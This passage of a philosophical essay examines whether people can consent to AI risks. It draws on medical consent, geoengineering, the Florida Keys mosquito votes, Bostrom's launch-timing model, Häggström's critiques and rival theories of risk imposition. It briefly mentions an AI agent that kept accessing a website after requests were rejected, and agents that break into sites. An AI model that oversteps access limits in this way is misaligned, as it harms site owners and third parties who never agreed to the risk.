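People influence one another, so refusals tend to cluster, which makes unanimity a little more likely than this calculation suggests. But one determined opponent is enough to prevent it, and most towns of 10,000 people have one.

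Doing nothing can also put people at risk. A flood barrier might protect 9,000 homes but send slightly more water towards one farm. If the farmer vetoes it, the 9,000 households face a danger they haven't agreed to either. So a rule that nobody may bear a risk without consenting to it forbids both building the barrier and leaving it unbuilt. Medicine mostly avoids this problem because one patient's refusal usually doesn't change the risks to anyone else.

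One response is to ask for something weaker than a veto and still call it informed consent. Hansson rejected this because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out", as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström quotes him in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025).

Hansson also thought that informed consent involves people too late. A doctor proposes a treatment and the patient says yes or no. But residents who object to a new road may want a different route, a tunnel or a better bus service, and they can't suggest one by signing or refusing to sign a form. People who object to an AI agent might likewise accept one that can't spend money or log in to other people's computers.

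He did allow for informed consent where a company deals with people one at a time, as it does with its customers and employees. Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, follow him in their study of nanomaterials, tiny engineered particles that manufacturers put in products from sports equipment to shoe polish. They accept that informed consent doesn't suit shared exposure, but think a buyer or a factory worker might be able to give it. Whether that consent is valid depends on the relationship, including how dependent one side is on the other and whether they share any interests. A worker who can't afford to lose her job can hardly consider the risk freely, let alone refuse it.

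These two groups correspond to people who choose to use an AI system and people whose employers introduce one. Neither includes third parties, such as a hotel guest whose booking someone else's AI agent cancels.

### Why people question technology more than medicine

The most obvious difference between a patient and a population is the number of people. In *Informed consent in fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) deliberately sets this difference aside and compares medicine with technology in three other respects.

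Medicine mainly aims at health, which almost everyone wants, so a surgeon and a patient rarely need to discuss whether recovery is worth having. Technology serves many aims that people disagree about. Dutch campaigners against masts for 3G mobile phones complained that the existing network was good enough and called the new masts "games-antennas for addicted consumers". If a phone company had asked residents only about the radiation from a mast, it would have missed their main objection, that nobody needed the mast.

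Asveld next compares knowledge of the risk in medicine and in technology. In medicine, experts estimate how big a risk is and the patient decides whether it is worth taking. A neurologist can tell a patient that a drug causes a brain infection in one person in 1,000, and the patient doesn't have to check the figure. Estimates of technological risk depend more on assumptions about how people will use a product and what might make it fail, so experts who make different assumptions get different answers. The public then argues about the size of the risk as well as whether to accept it. Asveld thinks the public's view should inform the decision without being binding, since experts are still likely to estimate the risk better than the public.

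Finally, patients are a more self-selected group. Someone who visits a doctor has already accepted that medicine works and that a doctor is a reasonable person to ask for help, whereas someone who lives near a phone mast hasn't made any such choice.

AI resembles technology more than medicine in all three respects. People disagree about what it is for and how dangerous it is. Häggström puts the present risk of human extinction from AI well above 10%, while many others think it negligible. Third parties are like the neighbours of the mast because they never sought help from an AI system.

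Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need more public debate than decisions about medicine, but that each individual should have a less decisive say in them. The argument for more debate is convincing. The argument for a weaker individual say is less so if it rests on the public being bad at estimating risk, because doctors must respect even a patient's mistaken refusal. A better reason to deny a veto to someone who lives near the mast is that she would be deciding for the whole town.

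### Actual, tacit, hypothetical and collective consent

Some looser senses of "consent" might suit a population better. Philosophers have discussed them in connection with geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would affect everyone on Earth. Wong (2015), in *Consenting to Geoengineering*, considers explicit, implied and hypothetical consent, and notes that researchers often talk about consent to geoengineering without examining what they mean by it.

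Suppose several governments plan to spray the particles. The cooling would prevent many deaths from heat, but it might reduce the rainfall on one man's farm. The farmer has read the plan carefully and says no.

*Actual consent* is the kind a patient gives by saying yes or signing a form. The farmer hasn't given it, so if the governments need it from everyone, they can't go ahead.

*Tacit consent* is agreement that others can infer from what someone does. A man who rolls up his sleeve for a nurse has agreed to the injection without saying a word. But the inference is fair only if he knew what his action meant and could easily have done something else. The governments might argue that the farmer accepted the plan by staying in a country that supports it. David Hume answered a similar argument about obedience to governments in the eighteenth century. He said we might as well claim that a man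 carried aboard a ship in his sleep accepts the captain's authority by staying, when he would drown if he left. The farmer has even less choice than Hume's passenger, because he can't leave the atmosphere at all. He has also said no, which is better evidence of his view than where he lives.

Developers might similarly argue that anyone who puts a website online has accepted visits from strangers and their software. This is reasonable for pages open to everyone. But the Australian health statistics website had rejected some of the OpenAI agent's requests, so its owners were more like the farmer.

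*Hypothetical consent* is the agreement a person would give under certain conditions, such as being well informed. Paramedics have to guess what an unconscious patient would want, but the farmer can speak for himself. If the governments claimed that he would agree if he were more reasonable, they would not be describing his own answer. Asking whether a reasonable person in his position could accept the plan is still a useful way to check whether it treats him fairly. If it does, its fairness justifies the plan, and nobody has to claim that he consented.

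Hypothetical consent works no better for people who haven't been born. We can't ask them, and no particular person exists yet whose wishes we could guess.

*Collective consent* is permission that a group gives through a vote or its representatives. It is also called collective authorisation, which is clearer because some members may not consent. If the farmer's country votes on the plan, he can campaign against it, cast a vote that counts as much as anyone else's, and try to reverse the decision later. That gives him more say than he would have under a government that doesn't ask, but if the plan passes despite his opposition, he still hasn't agreed to lose his rain.

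Accepting a voting system can plausibly count as accepting its results in a chess club, which people join knowing its rules and can leave if they dislike them. But most people are born into their country, and accepting elections doesn't mean accepting everything a majority might decide. If a town voted by 9,999 to 1 to test a new drug on the one person who voted against, the vote would do nothing to justify the test. So a majority can authorise some risks but not others, and we can't tell which by counting votes.

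*Earned Consent* (Pacaol and Tumulak, 2026) argues that consent to cooling the planet can be overridden. The paper has a point, since a farmer's refusal could leave other people to die of heat. But a government that overrides his refusal can't claim to have his consent, and has to justify its decision on some other ground.

### The mosquito votes in the Florida Keys

Communities sometimes vote on a new technology. In 2016 the company Oxitec wanted to test genetically modified mosquitoes in the Florida Keys to reduce the numbers of a species that spreads dengue and Zika. It planned to release males, which don't bite, carrying a gene that kills their offspring young. The FDA reviewed the proposal because it treated the mosquitoes' altered genes as an animal drug, and in August it found that a trial would have no significant impact on the environment.

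The proposed site was Key Haven, a small suburb near Key West. In November, Key Haven and the rest of the county held separate non-binding referendums. About 65 per cent of voters in Key Haven opposed a trial, but about 57 per cent of voters elsewhere in the county supported one. The elected mosquito control board then approved a trial outside Key Haven.

The opponents in Key Haven therefore got most of what they wanted. Opponents elsewhere, about 43 per cent of the voters, were outvoted. They couldn't opt out individually, because nobody can keep the mosquitoes out of one garden and let them into the next. When Oxitec released mosquitoes in 2021, it used a newer version at sites in other parts of the Keys. The board had approved this without a second referendum.

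The result also depended on who counted as the community. A single count of the whole county would have favoured a trial in Key Haven, because the suburb is tiny. Counting Key Haven separately protected its residents, who would have had the most contact with the mosquitoes. A vote cannot settle who counts as the community, because somebody has to decide who may vote before the voting starts.

The boundary is even harder to draw for AI. If Americans voted to let a company release a powerful agent, the vote would have no authority over Australians, yet an American company's agent has already entered an Australian health website. Americans make up about 4 per cent of the world's population.

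One defence of majority voting is that it tends to produce correct decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they vote independently, then the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. If 1,001 people each have a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If each has only a 45 per cent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. Voters who get most of their information about AI from the same few companies aren't independent, and they could easily make the same mistakes.

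Even a majority that is certain to be right about a risk can't consent for the minority. According to the encyclopedia, informed consent gives a single non-expert a veto.

Voters would also have to know what they were approving. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* observes that some AI systems change in unforeseeable ways after people have accepted the terms, and calls this "radical ignorance". Patients can consent to a drug with undiscovered side effects, but the drug stays the same. A developer may update an AI system every few weeks, so a referendum on one version would tell us little about whether voters would accept the next, unless they had approved rules in advance that every version had to meet.

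### Humanity as the patient

Plato compared a people to a patient when he argued against democracy. He said that those who need governing should go to someone able to govern, as the sick go to a doctor. Most people today reject this argument, along with the idea that patients should simply do what the doctor tells them.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He accepts that building it could kill everyone, but he thinks surgery is a better comparison than Russian roulette, which critics use. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day and everyone alive now will die eventually, while a successful superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

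If all of humanity is the patient, the premises that justify a dangerous drug may seem to apply to AI as well. The people who bear the risk are also the people who stand to gain, and there are no third parties because everyone is a patient.

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average without it. If it succeeds, he assumes that everyone's chance of dying each year falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties, which is about 0.07 per cent. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching raises life expectancy if:

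(1 − risk of killing everyone) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. At a 90 per cent risk, for instance, the average person could expect 140 more years of life instead of 40.

The answer depends heavily on the figure of 1,400 years. Bostrom also considers a success that adds only 20 years, so that people live another 60 on average, and the same calculation then gives a limit of 33 per cent. If he also assumes that life after a successful launch would be twice as good, each year counts double and the limit rises to 67 per cent.

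### When to launch

Patients can sometimes wait for a safer operation, and Bostrom's later models include the option of waiting. Waiting gives researchers time to make AI safer, but in his model one person in 40 dies each year in the meantime.

Suppose that the risk of killing everyone is 50 per cent today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. At first, waiting a year removes about five percentage points of risk, while about 2.5 per cent of people die during the wait, so it is worth waiting. But the improvements get smaller as the risk falls. By Bostrom's formula, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 19 per cent. If safety improves by only 1 per cent a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that, by the same formula, it is best to launch immediately at any risk below about 69 per cent.

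Other assumptions favour a longer delay. Many people care less about benefits in the distant future, and if each year counts for about 3 per cent less than the one before, the best date in the same example moves to about 11 years from now, when the risk is 15 per cent. People also tend to value an extra ten years less if they already expect to live for centuries. Few would toss a coin to double their remaining lifespan if tails meant immediate death. Accounting for this lengthens the best delay in many cases.

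Bostrom thinks safety research will advance fastest once researchers can study a nearly finished superintelligence. In his more detailed models, the best course is therefore often to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing the system. If researchers can test it during the pause, the results should determine how long the pause lasts. He would also wait longer if medicine found another way to slow ageing. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work into secret military projects, and says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

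### Whether there is one patient

In surgery, the person who takes the risk also makes the decision. People alive today would make different decisions about launching AI, because they have different amounts of life to lose. If success adds 20 years, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would be risking them for a chance of 80, and the highest risk worth taking would be 25 per cent. An 85-year-old with five years left would be risking them for a chance of 25, and could accept a risk of up to 80 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, launching would raise the older person's expected remaining years from 5 to 12.5 and reduce the younger person's from 60 to 40.

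Bostrom recognises this conflict. He says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, and he asks how a society should weigh their interests. He thinks a society that gives extra weight to those who are worse off should launch sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He rejects the view that people have had a full life by about 70, which would favour the young and a later launch, because old age might no longer bring illness and loneliness. Grandparents may also want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out.

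A planner can sensibly balance competing interests this way, but no surgeon would operate on a reluctant 20-year-old to benefit an 85-year-old in the next bed. So the comparison with surgery fails where consent matters most, because an AI launch would impose one person's choice on the other.

When Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum, readers raised related objections. One said that a surgeon asks the patient, whereas the paper has a planner decide by adding up years of life. Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably still make the final decision, and that analysing the options first helps, whoever ought to choose. That is a fair description of the purpose of a doctor's advice, but it means his calculation is only advice and can't replace the patient's agreement.

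His critics also said that people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They want their children to be happy, the world to be understandable, and humanity to survive. Bostrom answered that he had discussed families, that AI might explain the world better, and that he had set aside humanity's survival because it needed a separate analysis. Some readers thought this omission made the results useless, since by the same reasoning any earlier generation could have gambled humanity's future on a small chance of living for centuries. Others defended him, pointing out that people spend far more on the living than on distant descendants. Bostrom said he thought this perspective was worth working out but didn't regard it as the whole truth, and that governments care even less about future people than some of his critics suppose.

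The results change a great deal if people care even moderately about the future. One reader changed the model so that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example above, where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the launch then comes after almost 20 years instead of about nine, and the risk at launch falls from 19 to about 6 per cent.

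Another reader noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk could mean the share of people who die rather than the chance that everyone dies. By his first calculation, it would then be acceptable to kill 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, since 3 × 1,400 is 4,200 years and 100 × 40 is only 4,000. The patient's total lifespan increases only because "the patient" means all 100 people added together. The 97 who die get no benefit from the operation, and the calculation doesn't require their consent.

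### Häggström's majority

Häggström, one of Bostrom's sharpest critics, begins his 2025 paper with a taxi approaching a bridge that has started to lift. The driver asks the three passengers, who are close relatives, whether he should try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. They should obviously say no. But the driver did at least ask, whereas Häggström says that Sam Altman of OpenAI has asked very few or perhaps none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

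Häggström nevertheless agrees with Hansson that individual consent is unworkable for decisions on this scale. If everyone had a veto, he says, the technological progress that has made societies rich would have been impossible. He asks instead for democratic consent from the whole population. That would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters understood it well, and he thinks neither condition is met.

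Häggström's *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom, calls for a solid majority of the world's population to agree to superintelligence before anyone builds it. It criticizes Bostrom's paper for not mentioning consent at all, which it calls "a shockingly elitist mindset".

Requiring a worldwide majority would be a large improvement on letting a few companies decide. That majority would include many people who wouldn't share in the profits, and companies would have to explain the risk to them to win their votes. But there is no worldwide election. National elections wouldn't adequately replace one, since a majority in the few countries that build advanced AI could easily be a minority of the world. Even if there were one, and 70 per cent of eight billion people agreed, 2.4 billion would not have, and Häggström's own argument implies that those people haven't given informed consent.

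So his proposal is best understood as a way to decide who may legitimately take the risk. It can stop a minority from imposing a danger on everyone else, but it doesn't show that people were treated fairly if the danger falls on some more than others. Extinction is unusual because it would kill supporters and opponents alike. For ordinary harms, such as a scam or a break-in by an AI agent, a majority could vote for something that benefits it and puts most of the risk on others.

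Voters would also need to know whether they were accepting a risk once or repeatedly. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction from AI, which he calls his "Faust parameter", partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström points out that the risk would accumulate if each new model carried a separate 2 per cent chance of extinction. The chance that humanity would survive 35 such models is 0.98^35, or about 49 per cent, so people who had voted for a 2 per cent risk would face a total risk of more than 50 per cent.

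### What people say in surveys

Without a worldwide vote, surveys are the closest available evidence of what the public would accept. Häggström cites two polls as signs that a silent majority, at least in Western countries, wants to slow the race to superintelligence. In a 2023 survey of Americans, 63 per cent said that regulation should actively aim to prevent superintelligent AI. In a British survey from early 2025, 60 per cent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans, and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. Organisations that campaign on the dangers of AI commissioned both polls, and the wording of questions can affect the answers.

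These polls measure what people think governments should do, not how much risk they would accept. People who demand proof of safety may still accept some risk, since people also demand safe medicines and then take ones that occasionally kill. Häggström thinks the average person would not accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in order to live to 1,000. He may be right, but this is a guess.

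Researchers could estimate what risk the public would accept from AI with the method they used on women with irritable bowel syndrome. They would ask people to choose between pairs of imaginary futures, one with better medicine and a small risk of catastrophe and the other with neither. The answers would be much less reliable than the women's. The women knew what their symptoms were like, and the researchers could describe a perforated bowel accurately, but nobody knows what living for centuries is like or has a trustworthy estimate of the chance of extinction. The average would also hide a lot of disagreement, as it did among patients.

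Even a perfect survey wouldn't amount to consent. A patient who tells a pollster that she would probably accept a one-in-1,000 risk hasn't agreed to an operation. Survey respondents speak only for themselves, and a sample of 2,000 leaves out nearly everyone who would bear the risk. They may know little about the subject and have only a few seconds to answer. They also have no power to refuse, since a developer can carry on even if 60 per cent of the public want a ban.

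Surveys are better at showing that a population has not consented than that it has. If a developer claims that the public has accepted the risks of superintelligence because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, a poll in which most people want to prevent superintelligence is good evidence against the claim. Most people who use a chatbot to write emails have never been asked whether they accept those risks.

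## When it is permissible to put people at risk without their consent

A woman who drives to work slightly raises the chance that a pedestrian on her route will die that day. She can't ask everyone she passes for consent, so if it were always wrong to put people at risk without it, nobody could drive. But a rule that allowed any risk whose total benefit exceeds the expected harm would let a factory poison a few of its neighbours as long as enough customers each saved a little money.

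Philosophers have looked for a principle between these extremes, and an invented example helps to compare their answers. Suppose an AI agent pays bills, makes bookings and answers email for one million users. It saves each of them $100 a year, or $100 million in total. It also makes about 200 serious mistakes a year, such as deleting a small firm's records, and each one costs somebody $50,000. The expected harm, which is the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability and added up, is $10 million. The victims could be:

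- (a) users of the agent;
- (b) outsiders who gain nothing from it and receive no payment for their losses;
- (c) outsiders whom the users pay in full for their losses, at a cost of $10 per user;
- (d) outsiders who receive no payment, but who each gain $100 a year from agents that other people use, such as a hospital's agent that finds them earlier appointments.

In each case the mistakes fall at random on a group of one million people. Each person has a 1 in 5,000 chance of losing $50,000, which is an expected loss of $10.

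### The greatest total benefit

Utilitarians judge an action only by the total wellbeing it produces, and they count a given amount of wellbeing equally whoever has it. When the outcome is uncertain, most of them weight each possible outcome by its probability, because judging only by what actually happens gives odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (Hansson, 2007) describes a bridge with a 50 per cent chance of collapsing under a heavy load. If the engineers send the load across without reinforcing the bridge and it happens to hold, most people would still say they decided badly.

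If a dollar is worth the same to everyone, the agent does $90 million more good than harm in all four cases, so utilitarians would allow it. The economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a similar test in 1939, which an action passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. In case (b) the users could pay the victims $10 million and keep $90 million, so the agent passes. But the test doesn't require the users to pay, and the fact that they could have paid doesn't help a shopkeeper who lost $50,000.

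The main objection is that this approach ignores the difference between one person and another. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, points out that on this approach a large enough gain to one person can always justify another person's loss, and it makes no moral difference whether people run a danger for their own benefit or expose someone else to it. Cases (a) and (b) therefore get the same answer. Hansson gives another example. Suppose we must expose either one person to a 90 per cent chance of death or 100 people to a 1 per cent chance each. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a utilitarian who multiplies deaths by probabilities has to choose the first, though many people would rather share the danger.

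The economist John Harsanyi had a good reply to this kind of objection, which was to ask what rules people would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone. In case (b) there are one million users and one million outsiders, so a person who might be any of them would gain $45 on average. Anyone who cared only about the average would vote for the agent, and would find it hard to complain about a rule they would have chosen themselves.

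But the answer depends on how the imaginary choice is set up. The philosopher John Rawls also asked what people would choose without knowing their place in society, but he assumed that they wouldn't know the probabilities either. He thought they would then make the worst position as good as possible. In case (b) the worst-off person is an outsider who loses $50,000 and gets nothing, so Rawls's rule counts against the agent. Hansson doubts that either thought experiment helps much with actual risks, where outsiders know that they are outsiders.

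A utilitarian can also point out that money and wellbeing are different things. Losing $50,000 can ruin a family, while most users would hardly notice paying an extra $10. So utilitarians have a reason to prefer case (c) to case (b), as long as finding and paying the victims doesn't cost too much. This makes utilitarianism more humane, but it still allows case (b) if payment is impractical.

### Rights against being put at risk

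Other philosophers start from what people owe each individual. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of a rights-violating harm would itself violate someone's rights. The difficulty is easiest to see as an argument:

1. Everyone has a right that other people not harm them.
2. A right against a harm includes a right against any risk of that harm.
3. It is wrong to infringe a person's right without that person's consent.

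Therefore it is wrong to put anyone at any risk of harm without their consent.

Each premise sounds reasonable, but the conclusion would forbid almost everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem. Smith calls the claimed right against risk the Risk Thesis, and gives the example of making toast in a block of flats, which slightly raises the chance of a fire next door.

One way to justify putting people at risk without their consent is to deny that a mere risk infringes anyone's rights. *Risk and Rights* (Steigleder, 2012) discusses the legal philosopher Stephen Perry's version of this argument. Suppose a toxin in a factory's air gives a quarter of the workers a severe lung disease. If doctors knew enough about each worker's body, they could say in advance who would fall ill. The 25 per cent figure reflects the rate in the group and the doctors' ignorance, and a naturally resistant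 worker has suffered no harm. Claire Finkelstein disagrees and thinks being at risk is itself a kind of harm.

Perry nevertheless thinks that imposing a risk can infringe a person's rights, because people have an interest in the safety of their health as well as in their health itself. John Oberdiek's reason is that risks reduce people's freedom to choose a safe option. If a man buries mines in a field, his neighbours can no longer walk there safely, even if nobody ever steps on one. This seems right, and it applies well to AI agents. The owner of a small business may have to give up a simple website if strangers' agents keep trying to break into it.

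If there is a right against risk, it must have exceptions. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (Holm, 2016) examines two ways of making them. One is to hold that only risks above some threshold violate rights. Nozick objected that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If a harm that is certain to happen can violate rights however small it is, it is hard to see why a risk should have to reach a minimum probability to do so.

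The other way uses Judith Jarvis Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it. Someone who grabs a stranger's fire extinguisher to save a child infringes the stranger's property right but does nothing wrong, though he should replace the extinguisher. David McCarthy applied this distinction to risk, arguing that putting someone at risk infringes a right but can be permissible if there is a good enough reason and the person who creates the risk pays compensation. Holm thinks this approach also has serious practical problems. Taken literally, it means a driver would owe a fraction of a penny to every pedestrian she passed.

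Steigleder argues that people who create risks have rights too. If a general ban on some kind of risk would restrict everyone's freedom too much, people may impose that risk within limits, as when they make toast. If general permission would do too much damage to other people's wellbeing, anyone who imposes the risk has to justify it with a sufficient reason. Someone still has to judge how much restriction or damage is too much.

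On this view, case (b) looks wrong. Saving users $100 a year is a weak reason to expose strangers to losses of $50,000, especially when the users could pay for the damage. Case (c) is much easier to defend. The users in case (a) can waive their rights if they understand the risk and are free to refuse. The outsiders in case (d) gain something, but benefiting from someone else's agent doesn't mean they have waived their rights against this one.

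### What nobody could reasonably reject

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under his theory, contractualism, whether an action is wrong depends on what people would have good reason to object to, not on whether they actually consent. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer, 2025) explains the theory's two main rules. First, only individuals' own reasons count, so many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's large one. Second, it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

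Suppose killing Bob would spare ten million people some slight discomfort. A utilitarian has to check whether ten million small discomforts add up to more than a death. A contractualist compares Bob's death with any one person's discomfort and concludes that killing him is wrong.

This works well when everyone knows what will happen, but contractualists disagree about risk. One of their standard examples is air travel. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths and never fly, and each has a one in a million lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts. About ten of them will be injured, including Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses an arm.

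*Ex ante* contractualists compare people's prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. Each person on the ground faces a tiny risk, of the kind people accept when they cycle to work, while a ban would certainly deprive travellers of something valuable. On this view, flying is permissible. *Ex post* contractualists compare the losses that people can be expected to end up with. The chance that at least one person will be injured is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent. Anyone injured would lose far more than any traveller would lose from a ban, so on this view flying is wrong.

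Johann Frick defends the ex ante view with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death. Any parent thinking only of their own child would probably choose the second, and Frick thinks a government may choose it too, although about 1,000 children would die. James Lenman takes a related view and emphasises that people who create risks must take reasonable precautions.

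Now suppose that doctors know which 1,000 children the second vaccine would fail to protect. Those children can object that they are certain to die if it is used, so the ex ante view says to choose the first vaccine. Yet the second vaccine would leave the same number of children to die as before, and only the doctors' knowledge has changed. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the ex ante view has implications that most people who reject utilitarianism would find very hard to accept. He favours the ex post view.

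The ex ante view has a similarly odd result for the AI agent. In case (b) each outsider has an expected loss of $10 and each user would lose $100 from a ban, so the view permits the agent. If the same 200 losses fell on a group of only 50,000 people, each would have an expected loss of $200 and could reasonably object. The dividing line is a group of 100,000, where each person's expected loss is $100. A developer could therefore make its agent permissible by spreading the mistakes over more people, even though it would ruin just as many of them. A defender can reply that each person is safer in the larger group, but this would do little to console the 200 who are ruined.

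The ex post view has the opposite problem. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many contractualist principles in effect add up harms and benefits, and that the others would forbid all action if people applied them to ordinary life.

Endörfer replies that the ex post view forbids only risks that make it nearly certain that someone will suffer severe harm. His rough test is that the harm is foreseeable if each of *n* people has a 1 in *n* chance of suffering it. This is looser than he suggests, because the chance of at least one victim is only about 63 per cent if the risks are independent. Reaching 95 per cent takes a risk of about 3 in *n*. The AI agent's 200 expected losses are well above the one and three expected at these levels of risk.

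### Fifty cents or $500,000

Endörfer's more important reply is that compensation can make a risk acceptable. Nozick defined full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the harmful act had never happened. If $500,000 would do that for Jeb and the airlines pay it, the travellers who would lose their flights under a ban now have the largest complaint, so even the ex post view permits flying.

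The ex ante view has more difficulty explaining why anyone should pay Jeb after the accident. Giving $500,000 to each of the ten people who are injured costs $5 million, and so does giving 50 cents to each of the ten million people at risk. Both schemes have an expected value of 50 cents for everyone under the flight paths. If the airlines offered everyone $1 beforehand instead, a person who cared only about expected value would prefer the dollar. The airlines could then give Jeb a dollar and, after he lost his arm, say that they owed him nothing more, which Endörfer rightly calls callous.

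Defenders of the ex ante view answer, first, that everyone has a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer replies that if this duty is as generous as full compensation, the ex post view permits flying too and loses its main disadvantage. If it covers only emergency care, Jeb still has no arm and no income, though others could easily have compensated him.

The second answer is that people prefer insurance to a small payment. Endörfer replies that they would give up the insurance for a larger sum, such as $10,000. That would cost the airlines $100 billion instead of $5 million, and travellers could reasonably refuse to fund it. But a few dollars each might persuade most people, so his objection still holds.

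Compensating people doesn't always make it permissible to put them at risk. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, fires it once at a stranger's legs, and pays for the treatment. Almost everyone would say he has done wrong, because people can reasonably object to being treated that way as well as to the injury. Similarly, an AI developer couldn't defend deliberate break-ins by offering to pay for the damage.

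Money also cannot compensate someone for dying, so Endörfer accepts that the ex post view is very demanding, and suggests that perhaps planes shouldn't fly over people who don't benefit from air travel. But he thinks the view allows people to impose a deadly risk if doing so prevents more deaths than it causes. For example, ambulances may run red lights to save lives, but not to deliver cold medicine. If running red lights kills one pedestrian and saves two patients, a ban would lead to one more death.

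The ex post view rejects the AI agent in case (b), since $50,000 is a much larger loss than $100, and permits it in case (c). On this view, the 200 users in case (a) also have a serious complaint, though a weaker one if they understood the risk and could easily have refused it. In case (d), gaining $100 doesn't make up for losing $50,000, so the ex post view would permit the agent only if the victims were paid, or if agents in general saved more people from losses of that size.

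### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

Like Nozick, Hansson starts from a right, but he bases the exceptions on exchange. He holds that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and that overriding this right requires a justification. Driving is justified because neighbours may all drive and endanger one another, so each accepts a risk in return for a benefit.

Many people don't drive, so an exchange of identical risks isn't enough to justify the risk drivers impose on them. A man who can't drive still benefits from deliveries, buses and ambulances, and his wood stove slightly pollutes his neighbours' air. Hansson therefore allows exchanges of different kinds of risks and benefits. He considers it acceptable to expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

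This is stricter than adding up benefits, because each person at risk must gain, but more flexible than requiring consent, because nobody has a veto. In case (b) it forbids the agent, since the outsiders have an expected loss of $10 and no gain. In case (d) it probably permits the agent, because each outsider gains $100 against an expected loss of $10.

Case (c) is less clear. Full payment leaves the victims no worse off, but the criterion requires an advantage for the outsiders, and they have none. They have spent the year at risk so that other people could save money. To meet the criterion, they would need something more, such as a payment above their losses or a share of the benefits. This requirement is reasonable, because under full compensation alone the users keep the whole gain.

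The hardest question for Hansson is what counts as the system. In case (d), the outsiders' benefits come from other people's agents. If a government banned only this agent, the outsiders would keep those benefits and avoid an expected loss of $10, so it isn't obvious why the other agents' benefits should help justify this one. The best reply is that people run those other agents under the same rules. Someone who gains from a rule that lets agents put strangers at moderate risk can't fairly demand an exception whenever she is the stranger. But this reply works only for agents that are about as risky as usual, just as a drunk driver can't defend himself by pointing out that his victim benefits from roads.

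A company could also define the system very broadly, arguing that everyone benefits from modern technology and so should accept its agent. To prevent this, the test has to compare the system with alternatives, including one with the same benefits and safer agents. The benefits should also be ones that the person has reason to want, and Jeb may have no use for a quicker hospital booking.

Even then, Hansson's criterion doesn't say how large the outsiders' share of the gains should be for the system to be equitable. If they gained $11 each instead of $100, they would be $1 better off, while the users would be $100 better off. The system would still work to the outsiders' advantage, but many people would call it unfair.

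### Where the theories agree

| | (a) Users | (b) Unpaid outsiders | (c) Outsiders paid in full | (d) Outsiders who gain from other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total benefit | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rights, with compensation | Yes, if they agreed | No | Yes, if there is a good enough reason | Doubtful |
| Contractualism, ex ante | Yes | Yes, if the risk is spread widely | Yes | Yes |
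| Contractualism, ex post | Yes, if they chose freely | No | Yes | Only if agents prevent more losses of this size |
| Hansson's criterion | Yes | No | Only if they also gain something | Yes, if the system is equitable |

All of these theories can accept the agent when the harm falls on users who freely chose it. The next most widely accepted case is the one in which outsiders are harmed but fully compensated. The theories disagree most about case (b), in which outsiders are harmed and not compensated. A developer who defends its agent by its net gain is relying on the two theories that are least concerned with what happens to particular victims.

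The theories also agree that a developer shouldn't impose a risk it could easily remove. For a utilitarian, such a risk adds expected harm without adding any benefit. A rights theorist would say that nothing justifies it, and contractualists such as Yunmeng Cai argue that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available with less risk. So if better containment was available at a modest cost, a developer can't defend a badly contained test by citing the value of the research.

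### Which case AI is closest to

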